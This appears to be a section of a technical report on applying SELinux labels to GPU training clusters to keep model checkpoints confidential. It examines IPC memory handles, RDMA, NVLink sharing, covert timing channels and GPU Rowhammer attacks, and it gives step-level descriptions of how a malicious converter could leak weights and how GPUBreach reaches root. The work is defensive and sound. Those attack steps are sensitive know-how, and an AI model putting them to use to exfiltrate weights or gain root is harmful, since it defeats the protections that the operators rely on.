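NVIDIA says that on some Red Hat systems, GPU containers fail with the message "Insufficient Permissions" unless the user starts them with the option label=disable. It warns that this option turns off SELinux separation for the container and runs it under an unconfined type. But an older version of NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* includes the option, without a warning, in its ordinary sample commands for Podman, a program that runs containers. Users who copy those commands turn off the label checks before seeing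 any error.

The label=disable option matters most with the Trojan horse converter, because SELinux no longer stops the converter from copying the checkpoint into a widely readable folder. The converter can then make the copy if ordinary file permissions allow it and the operator has made that folder visible inside the container.

NVIDIA also has a safer method. *Running Containers*, its undated guide for DGX servers, tells users to start GPU containers with a dedicated type, nvidia_container_t, whose rules permit GPU access while SELinux stays on. Red Hat has published instructions for using NVIDIA's policy on ordinary servers running Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8. In them, the administrator first resets the labels on the driver's files and on everything in /dev, because the policy depends on correct labels. So running GPUs doesn't by itself justify turning SELinux off.

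CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, went further than label=disable and set its GPU nodes to permissive mode, which affects every process on a node, including those that never use the GPU. In an undated issue, *Re-enable selinux enforcing on GPU nodes*, CERN staff called this a security risk and asked for a way to enforce SELinux with the NVIDIA driver working normally.

Operators can also switch on a boolean, an optional group of rules in the SELinux policy. The boolean container_use_devices gives all containers permission to use all host devices. When a user, lejeczek, reported on the Podman mailing list that SELinux was blocking AMD's GPU device, someone suggested this boolean in reply. openSUSE's manual describes a narrower one, container_use_xserver_devices, which covers graphics devices and is off by default.

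Software can change these settings without the administrator noticing. Red Hat's *Security regression with respect to SELinux* reports that installing version 1.11.1 of the company's OpenShift sandboxed containers turned on the broad boolean. The installer needed access to one device, used for AMD's memory encryption, but the change opened every host device to ordinary containers. On a GPU node, those devices would include the GPUs. Red Hat listed the bug as unresolved.

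The five settings differ greatly in what they leave in place:

| Setting | What it affects | What SELinux still blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive mode | Every process on the machine | Nothing |
| label=disable | One container | Very little for that container, but other containers stay confined |
| container_use_devices | All containers | Access to other containers' files |
| container_use_xserver_devices | All containers | Other containers' files and most host devices |
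| nvidia_container_t | Containers the operator chooses | Anything the type's rules do not allow |

### Which problems have been fixed

Red Hat has fixed the blocked memory mapping. In *The container_use_devices boolean doesn't allow the map operation on NVIDIA GPU*, Dupont (2023) reported in June 2023 that a container running NVIDIA's basic status tool crashed even with the broad boolean on, because the boolean allowed containers to open the device but not to map its memory. Dupont worked around this by adding one rule that granted the map permission, a far narrower change than turning labels off. Red Hat released the fix in November (*RHBA 2023:6328*, 2023), along with one for the same fault on /dev/dri, the standard Linux graphics devices. Operators who had turned labels off because of this fault could then turn them back on.

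Another problem, with loading the driver, depends more on how a site sets up its containers. SELinux checks the type of a module's file before the kernel loads it. In a May 2023 forum post, *Installing the GPU operator on SELinux enforced-nodes*, Diana described a failure with NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs drivers on clusters. The site had SELinux on for the nodes but off in its container software, so the module's file had a general-purpose type and SELinux blocked it from loading. Relabeling the driver directory by hand fixed this, but the Operator's settings offered no easy way to automate it. An NVIDIA representative on the forum had no solution, and a second site reported the same failure.

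The longest-lasting problem has been wrong labels on the device files. In Murrell's November 2022 report, one NVIDIA device file had the generic type device_t, although Fedora's policy specified xserver_misc_device_t. The policy's maintainer explained that the driver had to ensure the file got the right label, possibly with help from the Linux device manager, and closed the report in March 2023 as something Fedora couldn't fix. In the December 2025 log, /dev/nvidiactl has the same generic type, and Red Hat listed that report as unresolved too.

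When a device file has the wrong type, an administrator can easily loosen the policy by accident. In the December 2025 case, a standard tool turned the logged denials into suggested rules, one of which would let the monitoring program send ioctls to any device of type device_t. Accepting that rule would also give the program access to every other device file with this generic label.

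## Which data flows through a GPU escape label checks?

SELinux compares labels when the training job opens the checkpoint file. Once the job has copied the parameters into GPU memory, most further transfers depend on checks of a process, user or address, not a label. This is true even if the driver has no bugs, because its designers did not build those checks to enforce sensitivity labels.

Suppose a training job at ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩ reads a checkpoint from disk and copies it to a GPU. The job copies the parameters to a second GPU in the same server over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and then sends them to a job on another host. They can reach that host through a network card and InfiniBand, a network common in large clusters, or over NVLink if both hosts are in the same NVLink rack.

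| Transfer | What decides whether it goes ahead | Does the decision use the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Disk to main memory | The kernel, with SELinux | Yes |
| Disk directly to GPU memory | The kernel when the job opens the file, then the storage and GPU modules | Only when the job opens the file |
| Main memory to GPU memory | Page tables that the GPU driver sets up and the GPU applies | No |
| One GPU to another within a process | The same page tables | No |
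| One process's GPU memory to another process | The GPU driver, plus SELinux if the memory travels as a file descriptor | Only for the file descriptor |
| GPU memory to the network card | The GPU driver, by owning process or secret token | No |
| Network card to another host over InfiniBand | The kernel when the job sets up the connection, then the network hardware | Yes, if the site has labeled its partitions |
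| GPU memory to another host over NVLink | The GPU driver and a memory-sharing service, by access to a channel file | Not for the data, but SELinux can label the channel file |

A flow marked "no" in the last column does little harm while the parameters stay inside the training job, because SELinux still stops the job from writing to an Internal file. The flow becomes dangerous when a process with another label gains access to the same GPU memory, or when a device carries the data to another machine.

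### Work that reaches the GPU without a system call

A CUDA program involves the kernel while it sets up, and very little afterward:

1. The program opens the device files and asks the driver for memory and a command queue, subject to SELinux's device-file checks.
2. The driver writes page tables for the GPU, which list the memory this program's commands may touch. It also maps the queue and a small control register, called a doorbell, into the program's own address space.
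3. The program writes commands into the queue, such as an instruction to copy a block from main memory.
4. The program writes to the doorbell, and the GPU fetches the commands and carries them out.

A training job repeats the last two steps for as long as it runs. Both are ordinary writes to mapped memory and need no system call, so SELinux does not check them. Engineers chose this design for speed, since a job may start thousands of GPU operations a second.

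The GPU's page tables restrict which memory the commands can reach. The GPU checks them on every access, which meets one of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, but they contain addresses and no labels. The driver sets their contents, so it does part of that monitor's work without the labels that a labeled system requires.

NVIDIA's driver cannot look up a GPU buffer's label, because SELinux attaches labels to files, processes, sockets and other objects that the Linux kernel manages, while a block of GPU memory exists only as a record inside the driver. The driver's own access checks use rights instead. In a copy of its source that DragonFly BSD hosts, one function decides whether a client may share an object by comparing the rights the client holds with the rights it needs. Debian's *rs_access.h* lists only three such rights: one for duplicating an object, one called "nice"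 and one for debugging.

### Sharing GPU memory between processes

Training jobs often run one process per GPU, and these processes need to read each other's buffers. CUDA has two ways to do this, and labels affect them differently.

NVIDIA's *Interprocess Communication* describes the older way to share GPU memory between processes. One process asks CUDA for a handle to a block of its GPU memory and passes the handle through shared memory or a file to another process, which opens it. The handle is a short string of bytes. SELinux controls access to the file that carries the handle but not to the GPU memory it refers to.

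The training job cannot write a handle into an Internal file, so it cannot offer its memory to the progress dashboard this way. But two malicious programs could reverse the roles:

1. The dashboard, at ⟨Internal, {Weights}⟩, allocates a GPU buffer and writes the handle to an Internal file.
2. The converter, at ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩, reads that file. The rules allow this, because the converter's label dominates the file's.
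3. The converter opens the handle and copies the checkpoint into the buffer.
4. The dashboard reads its own buffer.

Every file access obeys both label rules, yet a process that is not allowed to read the parameters still gets them. This is the second of the five cases, a malicious program that exploits no flaw. The attack is deduced from how handles and labels work, not demonstrated, and it works only if both programs can access the same GPU and the driver accepts the sharing.

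Containers can also prevent a program from opening these handles. *Kubernetes CUDA IPC* (2025) reports tests on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster. When the two programs were in separate pods, Kubernetes' units of deployment, the receiving program could open the handle only if it could see the other program's process. Containers normally hide their processes from each other, but an operator who wants GPU sharing to work may turn that off with the hostPID setting, which is unrelated to labels.

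Honest programs can also share data by accident. CUDA may place several small allocations in one larger block, and sharing a handle to one of them exposes the whole block. Developers can avoid this by sharing only allocations aligned to 2 MiB.

The newer way uses a file descriptor, the number by which a process refers to an open file. In NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management*, the exporting process obtains a descriptor for a GPU allocation and sends it to the other process over a local socket. When a process receives a descriptor, SELinux checks whether it may use descriptors from the process that created it. SELinux's standard multilevel policy forbids this if the two processes have different labels, unless the administrator has exempted one of them. That would stop the dashboard from passing its buffer up to the converter. The check happens only once, at the handover, and doesn't cover what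 either process later writes into the memory.

Such checks also depend on kernel developers setting up each kind of descriptor correctly. In June 2025, Linux maintainer Brauner (2025) accepted a fix for secretmem, which provides memory that even the kernel should not normally read. A missing step had let secretmem's descriptors bypass SELinux. The bug did not involve GPUs, but it shows how easily memory passed as a file descriptor can lose the checks that files get.

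### Several processes in one GPU context

A GPU context is the state that a GPU keeps for a program, including its address space and queued work. Each process normally has its own context. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs work from several processes at once through a shared server process, which helps when no single process can keep the GPU busy.

According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, processes that share a GPU through MPS have fully isolated GPU address spaces, so one cannot directly read another's buffers. By default, the MPS server accepts only processes from the same Linux user, but a labeled system also has to separate one user's processes when their labels differ. A researcher cleared for the checkpoint may run one job at Restricted and another at Internal under the same user name, and MPS would accept both. SELinux can keep them apart if its policy labels the files that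 programs use to contact the server, so the administrator has to know to include them.

MPS also has a multi-user mode, in which the server treats every program as if root had started it. NVIDIA tells administrators to enable this mode only if they can safely disregard isolation between users, which they never can on a system that separates users by clearance.

Even the default mode weakens the audit trail. Monitoring tools attribute all GPU activity to the server, so an administrator cannot tell from their output which process or label was responsible. The server also reports a fatal GPU fault caused by one program to every program on the affected GPUs, and it accepts no new work until they have all exited. An Internal job could therefore bring down a Restricted training run on the same GPU.

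### Direct transfers to network cards and disks

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA to transfers between two machines, which their network cards carry out. NVIDIA's version for GPU memory is GPUDirect RDMA, which the peer-memory module supports. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes how a program sets up a transfer:

1. The program gives its communication library the address of a GPU buffer.
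2. The network card's driver asks NVIDIA's driver to pin the buffer, which means fixing it in place and returning addresses the card can use.
3. NVIDIA's driver checks that the request comes from the process that owns the memory.
4. The network driver gives the addresses to the card, which reads the GPU's memory directly.

An older method replaces the ownership check with two tokens. Any program that knows both can map the address space they belong to, whatever the program's label, because NVIDIA's driver checks nothing else. Guessing the tokens is impractical because one is a random 64-bit number. NVIDIA has discouraged tokens since CUDA 6.0 but still supports them.

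Pinning can take milliseconds, so libraries usually leave a buffer pinned after the first transfer and reuse it. Later transfers can then start without entering the kernel. In what NVIDIA calls PeerDirect Async, the GPU controls the network card. If an administrator tightens the SELinux policy during a job, the pinned buffers stay available to the card, because NVIDIA's driver withdraws them when the program frees the memory or exits, not when the policy changes. GPUDirect RDMA also restricts how the site can configure the IOMMU, which affects the host's protection.

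Storage adapters can use the same mechanism, but label checks cover their transfers better than network transfers, which have no labeled file at either end. To load a checkpoint straight from disk into GPU memory, or to save a new one, a job must still open the file through the kernel, and SELinux compares the labels at that point.

### The exception: labeled InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand is the only network path in the table where SELinux can apply labels to traffic that bypasses the kernel. An InfiniBand network can be divided into partitions, each with a 16-bit number called a partition key. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns each port the partitions it may use. Programs communicate through queue pairs, each with a send queue and a receive queue. According to the OpenFabrics Alliance (2016), each pair belongs to one partition before any communication starts. The network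 hardware then enforces the partitions.

InfiniBand hardware generates RDMA traffic itself, so the kernel cannot inspect each message. But a program needs system calls to initialize a queue pair, and it must name the partition key and port it wants. *SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA* (Jurgens, 2017) adds a label check at this step to verify that the process may use that partition. The kernel also tracks which queue pairs use which partition. If the policy changes, it checks them again and can reset those that no longer have permission. GPUDirect RDMA does not do this for pinned buffers.

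The company could assign one partition to ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩ and another to ⟨Internal, {Weights}⟩ on every host. The syntax allows this. An example in Google's *Infiniband Statements* gives a range of partition keys a label with a level and two categories. The training job could then exchange parameters only with jobs whose labels allow them into the Restricted partition. The check uses the labels of the partition and of the process that owns the GPU buffer, so it works without inspecting the buffer.

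This protection has to be set up by hand. Moore (2017), a request to bring the feature to Red Hat's distribution, quotes the developers' explanation that the supplied policy labels only the default partition because the rest depends on each site's network. The partition key is a plain number, not a cryptographic key, so the scheme relies on the subnet manager, the network cards and the switches, all of which join the TCB. A separate SELinux permission controls which processes may manage the network, to keep ordinary programs from rearranging the partitions.

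The labels don't extend to RDMA networks other than InfiniBand. When another developer asked during the review whether they should, Jurgens (2016) answered that a label needs something unique to attach to, such as InfiniBand's partition key, and asked what the equivalent would be on other networks.

### Memory shared between hosts over NVLink

In NVIDIA's recent rack-scale systems, a job can bypass the InfiniBand check unintentionally. A GB200 NVL72 rack uses NVLink to connect 72 GPUs across 18 compute trays, each of which is a host with four GPUs and its own kernel. A program on one host can read GPU memory on another over NVLink as if it were local.

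According to NVIDIA, a process on the exporting host allocates GPU memory and obtains a handle, and the driver gives the memory an address on the NVLink fabric. The process sends the handle to its partner on the other host, usually through a standard communication library. The partner then imports the memory through its own driver. The two drivers need to exchange the address details, so each host runs a privileged service called IMEX (internode memory exchange), which passes them over the ordinary network. After that, the importing process reads and writes the remote memory with normal GPU instructions, which the GPU turns into NVLink packets without involving either host's kernel.

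Software may select this path automatically. NVIDIA says that version 3.0 of NVSHMEM, its library for sharing memory between GPUs, uses NVLink whenever two GPUs are on the same NVLink fabric. Jobs within a rack may therefore never use the InfiniBand partitions that an administrator has labeled.

Each IMEX channel is a device file, and a process can import memory only if it and the exporting process both have access to the same channel. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* describes the channels as isolation between users, enforced by file permissions or cgroups. Each user should have exactly one channel, with the same number on every host where that user's jobs run.

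The driver uses the lowest-numbered channel a user can access, so access is easy to misconfigure. In NVIDIA's example of a misconfigured machine, two users each have a private channel (1 and 2), but everyone can open channel 0, so the driver picks channel 0 for both users and they are not isolated from each other. A driver option, off by default, creates channel 0 automatically. NVIDIA intends it for settings such as single-user machines. The cloud company CoreWeave similarly warns its customers that multiple workloads in one "compute domain", its unit for assigning channels, may share memory unintentionally.

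Since channels are device files, a labeled site could improve on NVIDIA's instructions by creating one channel per label, giving each channel file the matching SELinux label on all 18 hosts, and removing channel 0. SELinux would then block the dashboard from opening the Restricted channel. The site would also have to keep each job from opening channels with a lower number than its own, or the driver might use the wrong one. NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* says its cluster software can start the IMEX service globally or separately for each job. Starting it per job reduces the number of programs that could share memory by accident.

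### Data left in GPU memory

The Orange Book's object-reuse rule requires the system to clear storage before another process can use it. GPUs have a large main memory and a small, fast local memory inside each processing block. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear local memory between programs.

Their attack needed no special rights and took fewer than ten lines of GPU code. One program filled local memory with known values, and another, possibly in a different container, read that memory before writing anything to it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, they recovered about 5.5 MB each time a GPU program ran, or 181 MB per query to a language model with seven billion parameters. From this data they could reconstruct the model's answer to another user by identifying which public model the victim was running, capturing the input to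 its last layer, and redoing the final calculation themselves.

That method would not have recovered a secret checkpoint, because the attackers needed their own copy of the weights and judged the last layer's weights too large to steal completely. But local memory does hold pieces of the weights while the GPU works on them. In a labeled system, any such leak breaks the object-reuse rule.

NVIDIA and Arm told the researchers that LeftoverLocals did not affect their devices, and the researchers found no leak on the two Intel GPUs they tested. At the start of February 2024, AMD's devices were still vulnerable, while Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some of theirs. Earlier academic work had found leaks of this kind on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with them.

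NVIDIA's answer covers local memory between programs but not the GPU's main memory, where the parameters stay for weeks. A GPU cannot detect that a scheduler has reassigned it to another user, so software has to clear its memory. NVIDIA's published modules include code that overwrites GPU memory as programs free it. However, part of the driver's memory management runs in closed firmware, so evaluators cannot confirm that no data is left behind. A site that has to satisfy the object-reuse rule should therefore still do its own clearing of the GPU between jobs.

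### A covert channel at 44 megabits per second

Two programs can also communicate without sharing any memory at all, through a covert channel that relies on timing.

Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, built a covert channel from one process to another on a GPU they shared under MPS. Each of the GPU's processing blocks has a load/store unit, through which nearly every memory access passes. When the sender floods the unit with requests, the receiver's memory accesses take longer, and the receiver can read slow and fast accesses as ones and zeros. The channel carried 20.0 megabits per second on a V100 and 44.0 on an H100.

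A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At 44 megabits per second, the converter could pass all of it to an Internal program in about seven hours. The Orange Book's guideline on covert channels classed bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high and those below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The H100 channel runs at 440,000 times the 100-bit threshold.

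SELinux cannot detect this traffic because both programs only read their own memory and a clock. A correct driver would not prevent it either. The defense is to keep programs with different labels from sharing a GPU at the same time.

Splitting the GPU in hardware is a weaker version of that defense. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions with their own memory and processing blocks. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack that still sent about 8,500 bits per second between two partitions of a GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. The attack exploited the hardware that moves frequently used pages from main memory to GPU memory. At that rate, copying the same model would take more than four years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds. Partitioning therefore helps a great deal to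 protect whole checkpoints but much less to protect small secrets.

### Giving each GPU one label at a time

The simplest remedy is to use each GPU as a single-level device, which serves only one label at a time and is cleared before the label changes. Jobs with different labels then no longer run together under MPS or use the load/store unit at the same time. The dashboard also can't set up a shared buffer with the converter, because the two never use the same GPU at the same time.

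MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs its shared supercomputers in a similar way, though it separates users rather than labels. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) explain in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that this is because GPUs have "no concept of data ownership". When the scheduler assigns a GPU to a job, it changes the permissions on the GPU's device file so that only the job's user can open it. Users cannot see GPUs that are not assigned to them. When the job ends, a script runs the vendor's steps for clearing the GPU.

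The laboratory later began assigning whole servers, so that once a user's job starts on a server, only that user's other jobs may join it. In a labeled system, this rule would needlessly separate two users with the same label, yet fail to separate one user's jobs at different labels. A site that adapted the scheme would have to make the scheduler read each job's label and refuse to reuse a GPU if the clearing script failed. The scheduler and the script would then be part of the TCB.

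The most obvious drawback is idle hardware. If a biology evaluation needs one GPU on a server with eight, the other seven go unused until someone submits more work with the same label. Prout and colleagues rejected the stricter option of one job per server because it wastes too much capacity when users run many small jobs. Large training runs fill whole servers anyway, so the idle hardware mainly affects evaluations, experiments and dashboards. Reliability improves somewhat, since a job that exhausts a server's memory can crash only its own user's work.

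The laboratory's approach also creates administrative work. Its staff maintain their own changes to the Linux kernel, which limit how users can share files, and they approve every project group before its members can exchange data. Some users find this bureaucratic. The designers considered mandatory labels but judged them too coarse, because labels divide a cluster into a few large zones and cannot separate thousands of users and projects inside a zone. An AI company with eight labels does need to separate a few large zones, so it could use labels for that and user permissions to control access within each zone.

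Their firewall allows a connection only if the same user owns both ends or the two belong to a suitable group. It inspects the ordinary network connections that most RDMA programs use to set up their transfers, but it does not cover transfers set up through InfiniBand's own connection manager. SELinux's label-based partition check would cover those, because it applies whenever a program initializes a queue pair.

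Data can still leak between separate GPUs over NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) put a sender and a receiver on different GPUs in one machine. The sender transmitted data by slowing the receiver's transfers with its own traffic, reaching 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78 percent. Leaking the 140-gigabyte model at that speed would take about six months. *NVBleed* tested P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left the NVSwitch chips in newer servers for future work.

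Giving each server a single label would close that channel as long as NVLink stays inside the server, but labeling each virtual machine separately might not. On Google's cloud, Zhang and colleagues could tell from one virtual machine which 3D character another was drawing, because performance counters on an otherwise unused NVLink connection revealed the other machine's traffic. The attacker first had to install an older driver that allowed access to the counters. In a GB200 rack, NVLink joins all 18 hosts, so a company would have to give all 72 GPUs the same label to rule out leaks over NVLink.

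## Does restricting a GPU's memory access protect the host kernel?

An IOMMU can keep a GPU out of most of the host kernel's memory, but it cannot stop the GPU from writing false data into the buffers it shares with its driver. In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto used such false data to give an ordinary CUDA program root access on a machine with its IOMMU enabled. A training node may be easier to attack, because some fast transfers between devices require a weaker IOMMU setting.

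### What the IOMMU lets through

When a GPU needs data from main memory, it sends a request over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects devices to the processor. A fully enabled IOMMU handles the request as follows:

1. It reads the identifier of the device that sent the request and finds the translation tables that the kernel keeps for that device.
2. It looks up the requested address in those tables.
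3. If an entry permits the access, the IOMMU substitutes the physical address and lets the request through.
4. If no entry permits it, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault to the kernel.

The IOMMU's tables map memory in pages, usually of at least 4 KB, so mapping a smaller buffer also exposes everything else on its page to the device. The tables normally apply to the whole device, not to each program that uses it. If a training job and a biology pipeline share a GPU, the IOMMU lets the GPU access both jobs' host buffers, and only the GPU's own page tables stop each job from accessing the other's.

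Each entry in those GPU page tables records a page's address and whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory. If it is in host memory, the GPU sends the address to the IOMMU, which translates it again. A hostile GPU program therefore has to get past both the GPU's and the IOMMU's tables before it can reach the kernel's memory directly.

How much the IOMMU protects depends on its setting:

| IOMMU setting | What happens to an address from the GPU | Host memory that a compromised GPU can reach |
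|---|---|---|
| Off | It goes to memory unchanged | All of it |
| Pass-through | The IOMMU maps it to the same physical address | All of it |
| Fully on | The IOMMU translates it through the GPU's tables | The driver's shared buffers and any memory that programs have opened to the GPU |

In pass-through mode, Linux skips IOMMU translation for the host's own devices because translation takes time, but it can still confine devices assigned to virtual machines. This mode is different from passing a device through to a virtual machine. An administrator who checks only whether the IOMMU is enabled could miss that, in this mode, the GPU can reach all of the host's memory.

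The IOMMU may also be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes this as the default in BIOS settings, the options stored in a machine's startup firmware.

### Where speed and isolation conflict

GPUs in a training server use PCIe to exchange data with network cards and, in servers without NVLink, with each other. If two devices are below the same PCIe switch, the switch can pass data directly between them. These transfers bypass the IOMMU, which is at the processor's end of the bus. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS) can make the switch route them through the IOMMU for checking, but this slows them down.

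NVIDIA has long advised operators to turn ACS off on training servers that don't use virtual machines. Its GPUDirect RDMA documentation also requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode, because physical addresses must be the same for all devices.

With ACS off, a compromised GPU can send requests to other devices on the same switch, including another GPU that holds the checkpoint, but a fully enabled IOMMU still limits its access to host memory. With the IOMMU in pass-through mode, the GPU can overwrite the kernel, including the code that compares labels.

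Virtual machines need ACS because, without it, a device assigned to one guest could access a device assigned to another. To recover speed in this setup, NVIDIA recommends Address Translation Services (ATS), which lets a network card request a translation from the IOMMU once and reuse it. The IOMMU normally accepts memory requests that use translated addresses without checking them again, so the site has to trust the card to use only addresses the IOMMU gave it.

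NVIDIA's security advice conflicts with its performance advice. According to OSG (2026), a bulletin from a consortium that pools computers for research, the notice NVIDIA published in August tells administrators to enable IOMMU isolation and verify that it works. A cluster that uses GPUDirect RDMA under the condition above can't do this on the same servers. A labeled site could keep full translation on the servers that run evaluations and unfamiliar code, and use pass-through only on servers that a single training run fills. A compromised GPU could still take over one of those servers, but the server would hold only one label's data.

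### GPUBreach: from a flipped bit to root

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in a neighboring row and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU and used the flips to make machine-learning models less accurate.

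In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether an unprivileged GPU program could use flipped bits to take over the whole machine. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and driver version 580.95.05. The IOMMU was on, and error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs small memory errors, was off. Two cloud providers they checked also leave ECC off by default on such cards. They assumed the attacker already knew where the kernel keeps certain data, which other known attacks can reveal.

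They first looked for weak spots in the card's memory. In six memory banks they found 34 bits that would flip, nine of them in useful positions, at a cost of about three hours per useful bit. The attack itself targets the GPU's page tables, which the driver stores in GPU memory:

1. The program fills GPU memory and times its own allocations. An unusually slow one shows that the driver has just created new page tables.
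2. Shortly before the driver needs more page tables, the program frees a page that contains a weak bit, and the driver puts the new tables there.
3. The program hammers the neighboring rows until the weak bit flips. One of its page-table entries now points to the wrong page of GPU memory.
4. The program gets the driver to place more page tables in that wrong page. It can now edit its own page tables and give itself access to any page on the GPU.

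This took 17 seconds on average. It works both when programs take turns on the GPU and when they run together under MPS, so the separate address spaces NVIDIA promises for MPS do not stop it.

On a labeled system, this alone would defeat the labels on a shared GPU. An Internal program could read the checkpoint's parameters while the training job was using them, without opening a file or asking the driver to share memory. Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights from a running inference server this way. They also recovered a private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.

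To reach the host, the attackers changed a page-table entry to point to host memory. The IOMMU limited them to buffers the driver had shared with the GPU, but one of these was the queue that holds the GSP's messages to the host driver. The attackers overwrote a message there before the driver read it.

Each message includes its own length. The driver copied that amount of data into a fixed-size buffer in kernel memory without checking that it would fit. The excess overwrote pointers stored just after the buffer. The driver later used one of those pointers to write a value to an address, both chosen by the attackers. They used that write to change the kernel's record of their process so that the process ran as root.

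The IOMMU worked as designed throughout, and the GPU wrote only to permitted memory. The driver, running on the processor, damaged the rest of the kernel.

Lin and colleagues ran the experiment on Ubuntu, which does not use SELinux by default, and stopped after gaining root access. SELinux can restrict even a root process, but a program that can write anywhere in kernel memory could also change its own SELinux label or turn off the checks.

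The researchers produced real bit flips only on the A6000. They saw none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4 server card, so they simulated flips on those and confirmed that the route from the GPU to root worked. That route depends on the driver, not the GPU model, and it worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The page-table attack also requires unified memory, which some virtual-GPU configurations turn off. Whether the attack works across MIG partitions or with confidential computing is unknown.

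### GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor

Two other teams published similar attacks at about the same time. According to The Hacker News, GDDRHammer changes the lowest level of the GPU's page tables and GeForge changes the level above it. Both then point the GPU at host memory, as GPUBreach does. But they access the kernel's memory directly instead of through a driver flaw, so a fully enabled IOMMU stops them. Pass-through mode should not stop them, since it leaves all host memory open to the GPU.

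heise online's *GPUBreach*, a news report, says that GeForge produces a root shell and GDDRHammer does not. This difference means little for a labeled system, because GDDRHammer lets a program read and write all of the host's memory, and that includes the labels.

ECC stopped all of these attacks. On the cards that the Toronto researchers tested, it adds one byte of checking data to every 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in that block and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different place, so the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports a successful repair. NVIDIA recommended ECC in July 2025, in a notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). This seemed enough at the time because the known attacks flipped too few bits to produce two or three errors in one block.

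*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that flips far more bits. As a defense, memory chips track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors. Attackers get around this by also accessing decoy rows, but earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy as often as the row that mattered. GPUThor accesses the important row 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. The GPU normally merges repeated requests from the same group of threads, so GPUThor spreads the requests across groups.

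GPUHammer produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000. GPUThor produced about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same card and about 378,000 on an RTX A5000. With ECC off, GPUThor took roughly a minute to find a usable flip and take control of the GPU's memory on each of the four workstation cards tested.

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not allow it. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one triple-bit error that it repaired wrongly without detecting the mistake.

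That one unnoticed error was enough to gain root access with the IOMMU on, through the same driver flaw that GPUBreach used. The detected errors were less useful because the GPU shuts down after such an error, though programs on it keep running for about 10 milliseconds. That was enough time to take over a host with its IOMMU off, but it made the longer route through the driver difficult. Finding exploitable errors took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

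The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the experiment shows it only for the A6000.

| Attack | IOMMU off | IOMMU fully on | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | Reads and writes all host memory | Stopped | No |
| GeForge | Root | Stopped | No |
| GPUBreach | Root | Root | No |
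| GPUThor | Root | Root | Yes, on an A6000 |

A single triple-bit error on one card is weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed elsewhere, but it shows that turning on both ECC and the IOMMU doesn't guarantee protection. GPUThor can also easily interrupt other people's work, since attacking the A6000 with ECC on shut down the GPU about once an hour.

### Can attackers flip bits in training GPUs?

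GPUs built for large training runs, such as the A100, H100 and B200, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. HBM stacks memory chips next to the processor. None of these attacks has flipped bits in HBM from a program running on a GPU.

There is little evidence that data-center GPUs are immune to Rowhammer bit flips. GPUHammer found none on an A100, but the same method found only eight in four banks of an A6000, where GPUThor later found about 57,000. The A100's memory could be safe, or GPUHammer's method could have been too weak. GPUThor's stronger method also found no flips on an A30, a data-center card with HBM2, but the researchers tested only one gigabyte of its memory. They suggest that the A30 may not be vulnerable, or that it may have a different built-in defense that a more sophisticated attack might get past. They did not test an H100 or B200.

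*An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) reports RowHammer bit flips in a real HBM2 chip, so HBM is not immune. Some parts of the chip were much more vulnerable than others, with error rates differing by up to 79 percent between channels. The paper also reports an undocumented defense that the chip's regular refresh operations trigger. An attacker on a GPU would have to bypass such a defense using only the memory accesses that GPU programs can make.

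Newer HBM3 chips have their own ECC in addition to the GPU's. In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues expect that enough simultaneous flips could still defeat it, as other researchers have shown for DDR5, a type of main memory. The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program it affects, which makes it harder to shut down everyone's work. This does not help when ECC misses an error.

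In 2025, NVIDIA advised using ECC on its training GPUs as well. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists data-center GPUs from the Volta to the Blackwell generation among the products the advice covered.

### The driver's trust in the GPU

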